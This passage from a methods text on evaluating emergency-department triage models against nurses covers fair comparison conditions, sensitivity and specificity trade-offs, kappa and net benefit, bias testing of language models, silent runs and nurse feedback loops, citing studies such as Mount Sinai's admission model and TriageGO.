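When nurses change triage levels after KATE's alerts, comparing KATE with the recorded levels would partly compare it with itself. A fair comparison therefore requires that neither the nurse nor the model has access to the other's answer. It must also meet five other conditions.

### Six conditions

*QUADAS-C*, a tool for judging the risk of bias in studies that compare diagnostic tests, covers whether every patient received all the tests or researchers assigned the tests at random, and whether the people interpreting each test knew the results of the others. In a triage study, the two tests are the nurse and the model. The other conditions in the table follow from the problems of timing, information and labels.

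| Condition | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|
| Same patients | One side gets easier cases |
| Same moment | The model uses what staff learned after the nurse decided |
| Same information | A difference in scores reflects the inputs, not the judgement |
| Same reference standard | The two scores measure different things |
| A stated operating point | Researchers pick the threshold that makes the model look best |
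| Answers given independently | One side's answer already contains the other's |

A reader can sometimes check the first condition from the published figures. Biesheuvel, Dongelmans and Elbers (2024), in *Artificial intelligence to advance acute and intensive care medicine*, describe a study by Chen and colleagues that compared a model with emergency physicians at predicting cardiac arrest in hospital or admission to intensive care. Specificity was almost the same, at 77% for the model and 78% for the physicians. Sensitivity was 95% and 41%, and accuracy 90% and 67%. Accuracy is an average of the other two, weighted by the share of patients who had the outcome:

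accuracy = share × sensitivity + (1 − share) × specificity

The model's figures are consistent with each other only if about 72% of patients had the outcome, and the physicians' only if about 30% did. Either one of the figures is wrong or the researchers scored the model and the physicians on different patients.

The third condition is the hardest to meet because the nurse sees the patient in person. Researchers can give the nurse only the typed form, which makes the information equal but removes part of how nurses normally work. Or they can let each side use what it would have in practice, but then the result can show only which does better, not which has better judgement. *Beyond Acuity Accuracy* compared two patient-facing tools with the recorded triage level in 10,030 cases and found more under-triage for acute neurological complaints with both. The nurses had vital signs and could see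 the patients, and the tools had neither, so the under-triage could be due to poor reasoning or missing information.

The same problem may explain a result that favoured nurses. *Predicting triage of pediatric patients in the emergency department* cites a study of 500 patients that used emergency doctors' decisions on a three-level scale as the reference standard. Nurses under-triaged about 3% of the patients in each of the two urgent groups, while the most accurate AI model under-triaged 26.5% of one group and 42.6% of the other. If the nurses and doctors saw the patients and the model had only a few typed fields, the comparison favoured the nurses because they had information in common with the doctors that the model lacked.

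### A point and a curve

A nurse's yes-or-no answers give one *operating point*, a pair of sensitivity and specificity, while a model has one for every possible threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more of the patients who have the outcome but also raises more false alarms. Plotting sensitivity against the false-alarm rate at every threshold gives a curve, and the AUC is the area under it.

*Comparing Machine Learning and Nurse Predictions for Hospital Admissions* (Nover, Bai and colleagues, 2025) is the largest direct comparison of this kind. At six Mount Sinai emergency departments in New York, 574 nurses recorded at the end of triage whether they expected the hospital to admit each adult patient. Their predictions covered 46,912 visits in September and October 2024. The model combined XGBoost, for the structured data, with a language model that read the triage notes. It was trained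 on about 1.8 million earlier visits and had an AUC of 0.894. The last row of the table is a rule that predicts nobody will be admitted.

| | Sensitivity | Specificity | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nurses | 64.8% | 85.7% | 81.6% |
| Model, threshold 0.2 | 83.3% | 79.5% | 80.2% |
| Model, threshold 0.3 | 70.8% | 88.9% | 85.4% |
| Model, threshold 0.5 | 45.3% | 96.7% | 86.7% |
| Always "no" | 0% | 100% | 80.6% |

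Accuracy is a poor measure for this comparison. The nurses found almost two thirds of the admissions, but their accuracy was only one point higher than that of a rule that always predicts "no". The model was most accurate at a threshold of 0.5, where it missed more than half of the admissions.

It is better to compare the two at the nurses' specificity. The nurses raised about 5,400 false alarms, while the model raised 4,195 at a threshold of 0.3 and 7,742 at 0.2. By interpolation between these two points, the model would have found about 75% of the 9,123 admitted patients with the same number of false alarms as the nurses. The nurses found 64.8%, or about 930 fewer patients. The choice of threshold can't explain the model's lead, because at 0.3 it had higher sensitivity and specificity than the nurses.

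Nurses' predictions could also be plotted as a curve if the nurses gave probabilities. Nover and colleagues cite a 2017 study in which nurses did worse than a simple scoring tool overall but better when they were confident of an admission. At Mount Sinai the nurses could answer only yes or no, so their answers did not show how confident they were.

### What the Mount Sinai model was given

The study's target is admission, not urgency, so a model that predicts admission better than the nurses is useful for planning beds but may not be better at deciding who should be seen first.

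The model and the nurses also had different information. The model's inputs included the nurse's own ESI level and triage note, as well as past diagnoses and counts of earlier visits and hospital stays from years of records. The ESI level, medical history and age were its three strongest single predictors.

Nover and colleagues also tested whether the nurses' answers added anything to the model. They used the model's prediction at a threshold of 0.5, counted the nurse's answer as a vote, and predicted admission if more than half the votes were for it. The combination was 86.2% accurate, against 86.7% for the model alone. They concluded that the nurses' predictions added no value.

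The test was too crude to support that conclusion. If the nurse and the model had one vote each, a majority required both to predict admission, so the nurse could veto an admission that the model predicted but could not add one that it missed. At this threshold the model missed 4,986 admissions, which is where a nurse could have helped most. The model also already used the nurse's judgement through the triage level and the note. A stronger test would compare the model trained with and without the nurse's answer.

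The nurses answered before anyone knew how the visit would end. But Nover and colleagues tested the model on stored records, not in real time, so some of the triage text may have been edited after the nurse answered.

### Nurses who draw the line in different places

The nurses' operating point is an average over 574 people, which puts them at a disadvantage. Suppose half the nurses predicted admission exactly as the model does at a threshold of 0.5, and the other half as it does at 0.2. Each nurse would be as good as the model, but together they would have a sensitivity of 64% and a specificity of 88%. At that specificity, the model would have a sensitivity of about 72% using one threshold for everyone. The nurses' combined result is worse because the average of two points on a curve that bulges upwards lies below the curve.

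Part of the model's ten-point lead may exist because nurses who judge patients equally well differ in how readily they say yes. The model's consistency is still an advantage for the hospital, which needs predictions that mean the same thing whoever is on duty. But the lead is weaker evidence that the model can tell patients apart better than a nurse can.

Nurses differ a great deal in how well they predict admission. *Accuracy of Triage Nurses in Predicting Patient Admissions* (Armstrong, Kanter-Eivin and colleagues, 2025) analysed 134,891 visits to a community emergency department in Ontario, where nurses had to predict admission as part of routine triage. Among nurses with at least 50 predictions, specificity was never below 84%, but sensitivity ranged from 0% to 100%. Some of that range is due to chance, because a nurse with 50 predictions would have seen only about seven patients who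 were admitted.

Overall, the Ontario nurses had a sensitivity of 36.6% and a specificity of 93.7%, and were much more cautious about saying yes than the Mount Sinai nurses. In Ontario, a yes brought an early visit from staff such as occupational therapists and discharge planners, whereas the Mount Sinai nurses answered for a study. The Ontario nurses were 85.8% accurate, slightly worse than always saying no (86.3%).

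These nurses can't be compared directly with the Mount Sinai model, which had a sensitivity of 57.9% at almost the same specificity. The patients were different, and so was the reference standard, since Armstrong and colleagues also counted patients who were admitted on a return visit within 30 days.

### Testing the difference

When the nurse and the model assess the same patients, most of the information about which is better lies in the patients on whom only one of them was right. Suppose they assess 1,000 patients. Both are right on 500 and both are wrong on 200. Only the model is right on 180, and only the nurse on 120. *McNemar's test* ignores the 700 patients on whom they did equally well and asks whether a split of 180 to 120 could be chance:

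χ² = (180 − 120)² / (180 + 120) = 12

A value this large would occur about once in 2,000 times if the two were equally good. A test that treated the two accuracies, 68% and 62%, as coming from separate groups of patients would put the chance at about one in 200. Pairing the results by patient makes the test more sensitive because it removes the differences between patients.

Nover and colleagues used McNemar's test to compare sensitivity, specificity and both predictive values. The test suits sensitivity, which concerns only the admitted patients, and specificity, which concerns only those not admitted. It does not suit predictive values, because the nurse and the model flagged different groups of patients.

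McNemar's test also assumes that the patients are independent of one another. In triage they are not, because one nurse assesses many patients and makes the same kind of mistake repeatedly. The usual correction multiplies the variance by the *design effect*:

design effect = 1 + (*m* − 1) × ρ

Here *m* is the number of patients per nurse, and ρ measures how similar one nurse's results are to each other, from 0 (no more similar than different nurses' results) to 1 (identical). The Mount Sinai nurses averaged 82 patients each. If ρ were 0.05, the design effect would be about 5, and the 46,912 visits would give as much information about the nurses' accuracy as 9,300 independent ones. The reported margin of ±0.3 points around 81.6% would grow to about ±0.7.

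Variation between nurses would not threaten a ten-point lead in sensitivity, but it could easily matter in a study with 20 nurses and a lead of three points. Researchers can account for it by resampling nurses, each with all their patients, instead of single visits. Variation between hospitals also needs to be accounted for, since staff in one department share training and habits. Six hospitals are too few to estimate that variation, so it is more informative to report the comparison separately for each hospital.

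Rutjes (2026), in *Methods for Evaluating Models, Tests And Biomarkers (MEMTAB)*, reports on a review of studies that compared diagnostic tests. The review found that most studies drew a conclusion about which test was better, but few gave enough statistical detail for readers to check it.

### Errors of different sizes

Admission is a yes-or-no question, whereas a triage level has an order. The most common measure for ordered levels is the quadratic weighted kappa. Each error counts as the square of its distance, so a two-level error counts four times as much as a one-level error. The total is then divided by the total that would occur by chance, given how often each side uses each level:

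kappa = 1 − (sum of squared errors observed) / (sum of squared errors expected by chance)

Kappa treats under-triage and over-triage as equally bad. In the invented example below, two triagers assess the same 200 patients, of whom 50 should be level 2, 100 level 3 and 50 level 4. Triager A makes only over-triage errors and Triager B only under-triage errors. The second column is a *cost matrix* written as a list. It gives the harm of each kind of error relative to assigning level 2 to a patient who should be level 3.

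| | Cost of each | Triager A | Triager B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0 | 160 | 160 |
| Level 2 patient given level 3 | 20 | 0 | 20 |
| Level 3 patient given level 4 | 3 | 0 | 20 |
| Level 3 patient given level 2 | 1 | 20 | 0 |
| Level 4 patient given level 3 | 1 | 20 | 0 |
| Accuracy | | 80% | 80% |
| Weighted kappa | | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Total cost | | 40 | 460 |

Triagers A and B have the same accuracy and kappa, but Triager B does more than ten times as much harm. That comparison depends on how heavily each type of error is weighted, which is a judgement that varies by department. Triager A puts 70 patients at level 2 instead of 50, and if there are only 50 monitored beds, some patients who need one will wait behind others who don't. The two triagers would do equal harm if each over-triage had a weight of 11.5 instead of 1.

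Kappa also depends on the mix of patients. If the 200 patients were split evenly between levels 2 and 3, with 20 errors in each direction, accuracy would still be 80% and every error would still be off by one level, but kappa would fall to 0.60. Kappas from hospitals with different patients are therefore hard to compare, but this problem does not affect a nurse and a model scored on the same patients.

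A cost matrix can also change which level the model should assign. Suppose the model gives the coughing 57-year-old a probability of 0.3 for level 2 and 0.7 for level 3. Level 3 is more probable, but at the costs above, assigning it has an expected cost of 0.3 × 20 = 6, while assigning level 2 has an expected cost of 0.7 × 1 = 0.7. A model designed to limit harm would therefore choose level 2, and would be wrong more often than not. A nurse who gives level 2 to every patient with worrying chest pain is making much the same choice. A study that scores only accuracy will therefore favour a model trained for accuracy over a nurse who weighs harm.

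### Net benefit

For yes-or-no decisions, *net benefit* puts both kinds of error on one scale without a full cost matrix. Raita, Goto and colleagues (2019), in *Emergency department triage prediction of clinical outcomes using machine learning models*, used it to weigh correct triage against over-triage. Its formula is:

net benefit = (true positives − false positives × *t* / (1 − *t*)) / all patients

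Here *t* is the threshold probability, the lowest chance of the outcome at which staff would want to act. A threshold of 0.2 means that missing one admission is as bad as preparing four beds that nobody needs. The table shows net benefit per 1,000 visits, calculated with the formula from the counts that Nover and colleagues published, with the nurses' counts worked out from their percentages.

| Threshold | Unneeded beds as bad as one missed admission | A bed for everyone | Nurses | Model |
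|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 9 | 105 | 113 | 146 |
| 0.2 | 4 | −7 | 97 | 121 |
| 0.3 | 2.3 | −151 | 77 | 99 |
| 0.5 | 1 | −611 | 11 | 62 |

The model does better than the nurses at every threshold. The gap is widest at 0.5, partly because the model's threshold moves with *t* while the nurses' answers stay the same. The nurses might have said yes less often if someone had told them how many unneeded beds were acceptable to avoid one missed admission.

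Net benefit also assumes that the model's probabilities are *calibrated*, meaning that about 30% of the patients given a probability of 0.3 are admitted. The published counts allow a rough check. Of the patients given a probability between 0.2 and 0.3, 24% were admitted, which is within the predicted range. The figure was 51% for probabilities between 0.4 and 0.5, and 65% for those between 0.5 and 0.6, so the model's higher probabilities were somewhat too low. A bed manager who used a cutoff of 50% would therefore miss some patients whose actual chance of admission was that high.

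Such checks are rarely possible because few models are reported in enough detail. *Using machine-learning risk prediction models to triage the acuity of undifferentiated patients* (Miles, Turner and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 92 triage models published up to 2019. Only 47 were reported with figures such as sensitivity or specificity, four with any measure of calibration, and one with the full counts of right and wrong predictions.

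### Outcome models against the five levels

Many studies compare a model with the recorded triage level by testing which better predicts an outcome such as death or intensive care. The best known early example is the system Levin and colleagues published in 2018. According to *Artificial intelligence assisted acute patient journey*, nurses assigned 65% of the 172,726 visits to level 3. The level 3 patients whom the model moved up to level 1 or 2 were almost five times as likely to have a critical outcome and twice as likely to be admitted to hospital. Those it moved down to level 4 or 5 had a lower risk.

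This is good evidence that level 3 mixes patients with very different risks, and that data available at triage can partly separate them. It is weaker evidence about whether the nurses did their job well. The outcomes favor the model, which was trained to predict them, whereas level 3 in the ESI depends mainly on expected resources. *Machine learning and artificial intelligence*, a review of uses in healthcare epidemiology, likewise describes the ESI as poorly correlated with the risk of a bad outcome. If so, the comparison mostly tests the scale rather than the nurses' use of it.

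Raita and colleagues compared four machine-learning models with the ESI on 135,470 adult visits from a national US survey covering 2007 to 2015. Their reference was a logistic regression with the nurse's ESI level as its only input. For critical care, defined as direct admission to intensive care or death in hospital, the reference had an AUC of 0.74, and the best model, a neural network, had an AUC of 0.86.

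The models' lead in sensitivity was even larger, with the neural network reaching 80% and the reference 50%. But the two were at different operating points, since the network flagged 10,298 of the 40,641 test patients and the reference in effect flagged only the 5,814 at levels 1 and 2. Also flagging a random 22% of the level 3 patients would bring the reference to the network's specificity and raise its sensitivity to about 58%. The network's lead would then shrink from 30 points to 21, which is still large.

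For hospital admission the comparison was reversed. The reference flagged levels 1 to 3, so it had higher sensitivity than the network (87% against 79%) but much lower specificity (42% against 71%). Goto, Camargo and colleagues (2019), in *Machine Learning–Based Prediction of Clinical Outcomes for Children During Emergency Department Triage*, found the same pattern in 52,037 visits by children, where machine learning had higher sensitivity for critical care and higher specificity for hospitalisation. In Raita's data, at least, which method had the higher sensitivity and which the higher specificity depended on where the regression's cutoff fell among the five triage levels.

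The totals don't show that the network missed some critically ill patients whom the nurses had caught. It flagged 317 of the 414 critically ill patients whom nurses had put at levels 3 to 5, but missed 69 of the 409 whom they had put at levels 1 and 2, including 10 at level 1. A department that replaced the nurses with the network would catch far more critical patients but miss some whom it now treats at once. A department that used the network only to raise levels would still catch every critical patient the nurses caught, but would add about 7,200 false alarms in these 40,641 visits.

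Two other features of the study favour the model. The nurses' scale has only five values, so many pairs of patients tie, and the AUC counts a tie as half right. A fairer test would divide the model's scores into five groups of the same sizes as the nurses' levels, and compare how many critical patients the nurses and the model each put in the top two. The model's inputs also included chronic illnesses taken from diagnosis codes. If these were codes for the same visit, they did not exist at triage.

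### What a pooled AUC does not show

Ashour and El-Banna (2026) combined much of this evidence in a systematic review. For four studies of critical care or deterioration in adults, the pooled AUC was 0.874 (95% confidence interval 0.845 to 0.898). In four studies that allowed a direct comparison, the model's AUC was 0.065 to 0.120 higher than that of conventional triage. Ashour and El-Banna nevertheless say that these results do not establish that the models are superior at thresholds a clinician would use.

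An AUC averages over every threshold, including ones that no department could use. Suppose Model A finds 40% of critical patients when it raises false alarms for 10% of non-critical patients, and 95% when it raises them for 40%. Model B finds 65% and 80% at the same false-alarm rates. Joining the points with straight lines gives Model A an AUC of 0.81 and Model B one of 0.79. But a department that can tolerate false alarms for only 10% of its non-critical patients should choose Model B, which would find 25 more of every 100 critical patients.

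A pooled AUC also does not measure the nurse's performance. The differences between the models' and nurses' AUCs come closer to a comparison, but they compare a finely graded score with a five-level scale, and Ashour and El-Banna could not pool them because the studies did not report how uncertain the paired differences were. About 94% of the variation in AUC came from real differences between studies rather than chance, and the review's prediction interval for the AUC in a new setting is 0.803 to 0.922. In Nguyen's Boston data, nurses' levels alone had an AUC of 0.818 for patients under 65, which falls within that interval, although the outcome there was not quite the same.

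Ashour and El-Banna also projected 12 to 38 fewer missed critical patients and 45 to 120 more false alarms per 10,000 visits, or three or four false alarms for each extra patient found. Raita's neural network, at the threshold used in that study, found 61 more critical patients per 10,000 visits than the triage levels did and raised about 1,040 more false alarms, or 17 for each extra patient. Ashour and El-Banna's projection depends on assumptions about how common critical illness is and where the threshold lies, and Raita's counts suggest that these were generous.

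### Results for subgroups

A model can beat nurses overall and still do worse than them for some patients. In the Ontario data, nurses were best at predicting admission for patients with confusion, altered consciousness or odd behaviour, and for those with social problems. Nurses notice these things in person, but forms record them badly. Comparing predictions by complaint might therefore show that nurses do better on confusion and the model does better on chest pain.

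Researchers should also report sensitivity and specificity for both the model and the nurse in each subgroup, because a single threshold can give a model different specificities for old and young patients. Each subgroup needs enough patients, and the groups that matter most are often small. Lee, Shang and colleagues (2026), in *From Promising Capabilities to Pervasive Bias*, examined sex and race in combination, since a model may treat Black women worse without treating women or Black patients as a whole much worse. However, combining sex and race makes the groups even smaller.

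"Fair" also has several meanings. *EQUITRIAGE* separates group parity (the same results for men and women on average), counterfactual invariance (the same answer when only the patient's gender changes) and calibration by gender. A model can pass one of these tests and fail another. For example, if changing "man" to "woman" raises the urgency of 10% of patients and lowers that of another 10%, the averages for men and women stay equal, even though 20% of patients get a different answer.

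### Changing one detail in a record

Tests of counterfactual invariance check whether a model's answer changes when one detail that should not matter is changed in a record. *EQUITRIAGE* did this with 9,346 pairs of records from MIMIC-IV-ED that differed only in the patient's gender. All five language models exceeded the 5% limit on changed answers that had been set in advance, with rates from 9.9% for GPT-4.1-Nano to 43.8% for Nemotron-3-Super. Asking the models to reason step by step made four of the five less consistent and moved the answers of all five further from the triage levels the nurses assigned.

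These rates are hard to interpret without a baseline, because some language models give different answers to the same record on different runs. Researchers should also submit each record twice unchanged and subtract the rate at which the two answers differ. Gender can still be relevant even though the study left out 22 plainly sex-linked cases. A woman of 25 with pain low in the abdomen may have an ectopic pregnancy, so a nurse could reasonably treat her differently from a man with the same pain.

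The choice of detail raises the same difficulty. *Uncovering Latent Bias in LLM-Based Emergency Department Triage Through Proxy Variables* added 32 pairs of favourable and unfavourable descriptions to 220 records and gave them to GPT-4o-mini, a small and now old model. Some details moved the triage level in the same direction whether the description was favourable or not. A test with only those two versions would have missed this, which is a reason to include a third version with no added detail. But a careful nurse would consider some of the details, such as leaving hospital within the past two weeks.

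*Outcome-grounded effect of clinically stigmatizing information on large language model emergency triage prioritization*, a UT Southwestern Medical Center study by Philip Jarrett and colleagues in *npj Digital Medicine*, deals with this by checking the model's answers against what happened to the patients. According to UT Southwestern's *Artificial intelligence-enabled triage tools may reflect human biases* (2026), the researchers took records from Stanford and Beth Israel Deaconess and paired patients who had seemed about equally ill on arrival. They asked three open-source language models which of the two was more likely to deteriorate and should go first, then asked again after adding details such as psychiatric history, drug use or frequent visits. A changed answer counted as harmful if it moved the model away from the patient who later got worse.

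Alexander (2026), in *Scientists tested AI tools that help ERs decide who goes first*, reports 221,556 comparisons with 18 kinds of added detail. Describing a patient as a frequent visitor caused harmful changes in every model and dataset, in up to 9.4% of comparisons. Adding a psychiatric history did so in up to 9.5%. Stigmatising wording caused harmful changes more often than neutral wording, by 1.4 to 7.1 percentage points. Adding race, language or insurance status had no consistent harmful effect.

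Part of the apparent effect of wording may come from differences in the facts described. One neutral description was of opioid use disorder "on maintenance therapy", while its stigmatising counterpart was of active heroin injection, last used that day. These are different patients, so the gap does not measure the effect of tone alone. That doesn't excuse the models, because recent injecting is, if anything, a reason for more concern.

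The study tested only models, so it can't show whether a nurse would have done better. Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intolerance*, note that stigmatising language in notes is also known to skew clinicians' decisions. Researchers could test triage nurses on the same pairs of records. A nurse who saw both versions of a record would realise what was being tested, so each nurse would have to see only one, chosen at random, and the researchers would compare the nurses' average responses to the two versions. A hospital could then learn whether the model would add a bias to its triage or only repeat one that its nurses already have.

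## Testing the model in live use

A model can do badly at the triage desk even if its inputs were clean, its labels defensible and its comparison with nurses fair. Researchers usually test on a *data warehouse*, a copy of the hospital's records that staff have tidied and reorganised for research, but at the desk the model must use live data. Nurses then read its suggestions and sometimes change the triage levels they assign, so the recorded levels are no longer independent of the model.

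### From the warehouse to the live feed

Live data differ from warehouse data in delay, format and completeness. At the University of Michigan, entries took between a day and a week to reach the research warehouse (Ötles, Oh and colleagues, 2021, *Mind the Performance Gap*). To run a model on current patients, the team had to build a second feed, which could still lag by up to eight hours. That delay was acceptable for a model that ran once a day on people already in hospital, but a triage model needs the complaint and vital signs within seconds.

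A change of file or text format can make a model fail without producing an error message. *The silent trial* (Kwong, Erdman and colleagues, 2022) describes a model that predicted from ultrasound images which infants with swollen kidneys would need surgery. It had an AUC of 0.90 on old images kept out of training and 0.50 on new patients, where it flagged every kidney. The team first suspected differences in the new patients, who were younger and more often had the blockage on the right side, but adding age and side to the model raised the AUC only to 0.51. The main cause was that the old images were JPEG files and many of the new ones were PNG files. Saving the new images as JPEGs brought the AUC to 0.85. Triage text could change similarly, for example if clerks who used to type "cough" began choosing "respiratory symptoms" from a menu.

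Researchers testing a model on stored visits can drop incomplete records, but a model in live use can't. *Interpretable Deep Learning System for Identifying Critical Patients* (Lin, Deng and colleagues, 2024) describes a triage model built at National Taiwan University Hospital. The researchers started with 745,441 stored visits and kept 268,716 after cleaning, which included removing records with missing or unreasonable values. In live use, a nurse who mistypes a blood pressure still needs a triage label for that patient.

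### The silent run

In a *silent run*, the model makes predictions for patients as they arrive, but nobody treating them sees the output. Lana Tikhomirov and colleagues (2026), in *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence*, define it as testing a model prospectively in its intended setting without affecting patients' care or the hospital's operations.

At triage, the run could work as follows. When the nurse saves the coughing 57-year-old's form at 10:05, the software passes the model whatever the record holds at that moment and stores the exact inputs, the time, the prediction and any error. If the model expects a diagnosis code for the visit, that field is empty because nobody has entered one yet. The run therefore tests whether each input is readable when the decision is made, without relying on time stamps that may be wrong or missing. Researchers have to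 examine the stored inputs to find the missing ones, since many models accept missing values and return a triage level anyway.

Some weeks after a visit, the researchers extract its record from the data warehouse and compare it with the live record the model used. Suppose the warehouse has a breathing rate of 26, but the live record had none because the nurse typed it in after saving the form. The model may have given level 3 at the desk and level 2 in the retrospective test.

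A silent run does not catch every leak, since the bed request at 10:02 would still get through. But the nurse still assigns triage levels independently of the model during the run, so it is the best time to compare the nurse's levels with the model's on the same patients.

### Separating change over time from change of data source

A model may do worse in live use than in a retrospective test because the patients or the data have changed. Ötles and colleagues separated these two causes using a model that predicted which hospital patients would develop an infection with *Clostridioides difficile*, a bacterium that causes severe diarrhoea. The model ran daily from July 2020 to June 2021, with scores hidden from clinicians, and covered 26,864 hospital stays. They then extracted the same stays from the data warehouse and scored them again.

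| Period | Data source | AUC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019–20 | Warehouse | 0.778 | 0.163 |
| 2020–21 | Warehouse | 0.783 | 0.186 |
| 2020–21 | Live feed | 0.767 | 0.189 |

The first two rows differ only in period, and the last two only in data source, so the total loss of AUC splits into two parts:

total gap = (0.778 − 0.783) + (0.783 − 0.767) = −0.005 + 0.016 = 0.011

The model's ranking of patients improved slightly with the change of year but worsened with the live feed. Its Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and what happened (lower is better), worsened almost entirely with the change of year. The team attributes many of the changes between the two years to the pandemic.

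The AUC gap is small and uncertain. Only 188 of the patients became infected, and the 95% confidence interval for the gap runs from −0.033 to 0.056, so there may have been no loss in AUC. The comparison of individual inputs is more informative. Of the 8,070 inputs, 77% differed between the live and warehouse versions at least once, and 20% differed on more than 1% of patient-days.

To see which differences mattered, the team replaced groups of live inputs with their warehouse versions. Replacing the medication history helped most, raising the AUC from 0.769 to 0.787 in the first half of the run. This history should have been settled before the patient arrived, but the warehouse lagged, so the team had to fill in the most recent days from the live feed. A triage model that uses history on file could have the same problem with a patient who left hospital on Monday and returns on Wednesday.

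The live system also failed on 10 of 356 days. Among the 46 stays whose live and warehouse scores differed most, 41 included many days without a score. In an emergency department, a similar fault would leave nurses without suggestions for hours, so a hospital needs to know that nurses can still triage well without them.

Ötles and colleagues recommend processing historical and live data with the same code and choosing inputs that staff rarely revise. They replaced drug orders, which physicians often cancel, with records of drugs given. This suits a hospital ward but not triage, because drugs are given in the department too late for the model to use them.

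### Live tests in triage

Lin and colleagues tested their triage model in the emergency department from September to December 2022, before its official launch, and included almost 6,500 patients. The model returned predictions within 10 seconds and correctly predicted 2,085 of 2,539 discharges (82.1%) and 194 of 316 admissions (61.4%). These counts cover fewer than half of the patients, and Lin and colleagues do not explain what happened to the rest.

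The model was right for 80% of the patients counted, whereas a rule that always predicted discharge would have been right for 89%. Only 30% of the patients the model predicted would be admitted actually were. It also missed 39% of the patients who were admitted, which weakens the case for accepting that many false alarms in order to find more admitted patients.

The field test could not measure the accuracy of the triage levels because labelling every patient was too much work. Physicians had assigned reference levels to 901 earlier patients, but not to everyone in the live test. The model spread patients fairly evenly over the levels, while the hospital's own triage put most at level 3. Without reference levels, it is unclear which was better. A silent run needs a labelling plan before it starts. If a panel labelled 400 random visits, it could estimate an accuracy of about 75% to within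 about four percentage points.

Silent runs are becoming more common elsewhere in hospitals. In *Clinically-applicable prediction of hospital stay and patient similarity retrieval in paediatric cardiology*, researchers at Great Ormond Street Hospital in London stored predictions for 1,052 admissions over six months in 2024 without showing them to clinicians. But according to Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026), Tikhomirov's group found that researchers conduct such runs in very different ways and lack clear guidelines. This work is less common in emergency departments. Among the 46 papers in their survey, Srirag and colleagues found only one prospective study and no model deployed in an emergency department's workflow.

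### When nurses see the suggestion

Clinicians may not use a model's suggestion even when they see it. *Applications of machine learning to undifferentiated chest pain in the emergency department*, a systematic review, describes a 2003 study in which emergency physicians saw a neural network's estimate of whether a patient was having a heart attack. The estimate changed the decision for two patients, less than 1%. In a survey, 70% of the physicians believed the network was correct but only 7% had used it, mainly because its estimate came too late or confirmed what they already suspected.

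If nurses follow suggestions, their levels agree with the model's more often, whether or not the suggestions are good. Suppose nurses working alone are right for 60% of patients, and the model's errors are independent of theirs. As before, when both are wrong, they choose the same wrong level half the time. Now suppose the nurses see the model's suggestion and, when they disagree with it, adopt it half the time, regardless of whether it is right.

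| Accuracy of the model | Agreement before | Agreement after | Nurses' accuracy before | Nurses' accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 76% | 50% | 75% | 60% | 68% |
| 60% | 44% | 72% | 60% | 60% |
| 50% | 40% | 70% | 60% | 55% |

Agreement rises by 25 to 30 points in every row, including the last, where the model makes nurses' decisions worse. Real nurses are presumably more likely to accept good suggestions than bad ones, which would improve the figures in the last column, but agreement doesn't measure whether they do.

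Retraining the model on levels that nurses chose after seeing its suggestions trains it partly on its own output. Suppose 45% of nurses would give patients like the 57-year-old level 2 and 55% would give level 3. A model trained on their levels suggests 3. If half of the nurses who preferred level 2 accept the suggestion, only 22.5% of such patients will be recorded as level 2 the next year. The retrained model will then give level 3 a probability of 0.78 instead of 0.55, though it has learned nothing new about these patients.

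The feedback loop can also prevent a correction. Suppose new training persuades 70% of nurses that level 2 is right. If half of them still accept the model's suggestion of level 3, only 35% of the records will show level 2, and the model will keep suggesting level 3.

Recording the nurse's triage level before showing the model's suggestion keeps that label independent of the suggestion. The nurse enters a level, the software locks it and shows the suggestion, and the nurse then confirms or changes the level. The software saves the first level, the suggestion and the final level. This adds a few seconds per patient, and nurses may become careless with the first level if they expect the software to catch mistakes.

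A hospital can hide the model's suggestion for a random share of visits. If it did this for 10% of 90,000 visits a year, it would have 9,000 triage levels that nurses chose without the model, to train on and to compare with the rest. At the roughly 6% rate of critical outcomes in Nguyen's Boston data, about 550 of those patients would die or go to intensive care, enough to estimate an under-triage rate of 12% to within about three percentage points. Hiding a warning about a very sick patient is harder to justify once the hospital has good evidence that the warnings help. Nurses also learn from the suggestions they see, so the levels they choose without the model may drift towards the model's over time.

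**Logging overrides** means storing every suggestion with the model version, the time it appeared, the nurse's response and, ideally, the nurse's reason. A reason such as "daughter reports confusion" would point to information the model lacks. However, the log cannot reveal mistakes that the nurse and the model share.

*Auditor models to suppress poor artificial intelligence predictions* uses a second model to hide predictions that are probably wrong or very uncertain. The researchers tested the method on emergency triage data with simulated decision-makers. A hospital that used it would still need to hide some predictions at random, because the patients whose predictions the second model hides are not typical.

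### TriageGO in three departments

The largest study of triage software in live use examined TriageGO, a commercial successor to the system that Levin and colleagues published in 2018. Like that system, TriageGO predicts a patient's risks and turns them into a triage level. Its predictions use age, sex, arrival mode, vital signs, complaint and current medical problems. It recommends level 1 or 2 for patients at high risk of critical care (intensive care or death in hospital) or emergency surgery, and level 3, 4 or 5 for the rest, depending on their chance of admission. The nurse sees the recommendation with an explanation and makes the final decision.

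*Impact of Artificial Intelligence–Based Triage Decision Support on Emergency Department Care* (Taylor, Chmura and colleagues, 2025) compared 174,648 visits to three departments in one American health system, from the 180 days before and the 180 days after each began using the software. The share of patients needing critical care who were identified at triage rose from 78.8% to 83.1%, and the time to the first care area fell from 12 minutes to 8. Identifying these patients is a better measure here than agreement with the software, because nurses can raise agreement just by accepting its suggestions, even when they are wrong.

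*AI-Based Triage Decision Support*, a follow-up by Levin, Steinhart and colleagues (2026), reports that nurses put 23.9% of patients at levels 4 and 5 before the change and 35.4% after it, while level 3 fell from 48.8% to 39.7%. The number of patients at levels 1 and 2 barely changed, from 22,769 to 22,721, so nurses did not find more critical patients simply by calling more people urgent.

A before-and-after design cannot separate the software's effect from anything else that changed at the same time. The departments had 7,840 more visits in the second period. If all the extra patients had minor problems and nurses triaged everyone as before, the share at levels 4 and 5 would have risen to 30.4%, which would account for more than half of the observed increase. That assumption is extreme, but the first department started in May 2021, so its earlier period probably fell in a pandemic winter,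 when people with mild complaints may have stayed away. The half-year periods also cover different seasons, with different illnesses.

Part of the shift may also come from TriageGO using a different rule from the ESI. Under the ESI, a patient who needs blood tests and a scan is level 3 even if they will almost certainly go home. TriageGO bases this part of the scale on the chance of admission, so it could recommend level 4 for the same patient. That may be a sensible way to keep patients moving, but the resulting shift does not show that nurses apply the ESI more accurately.

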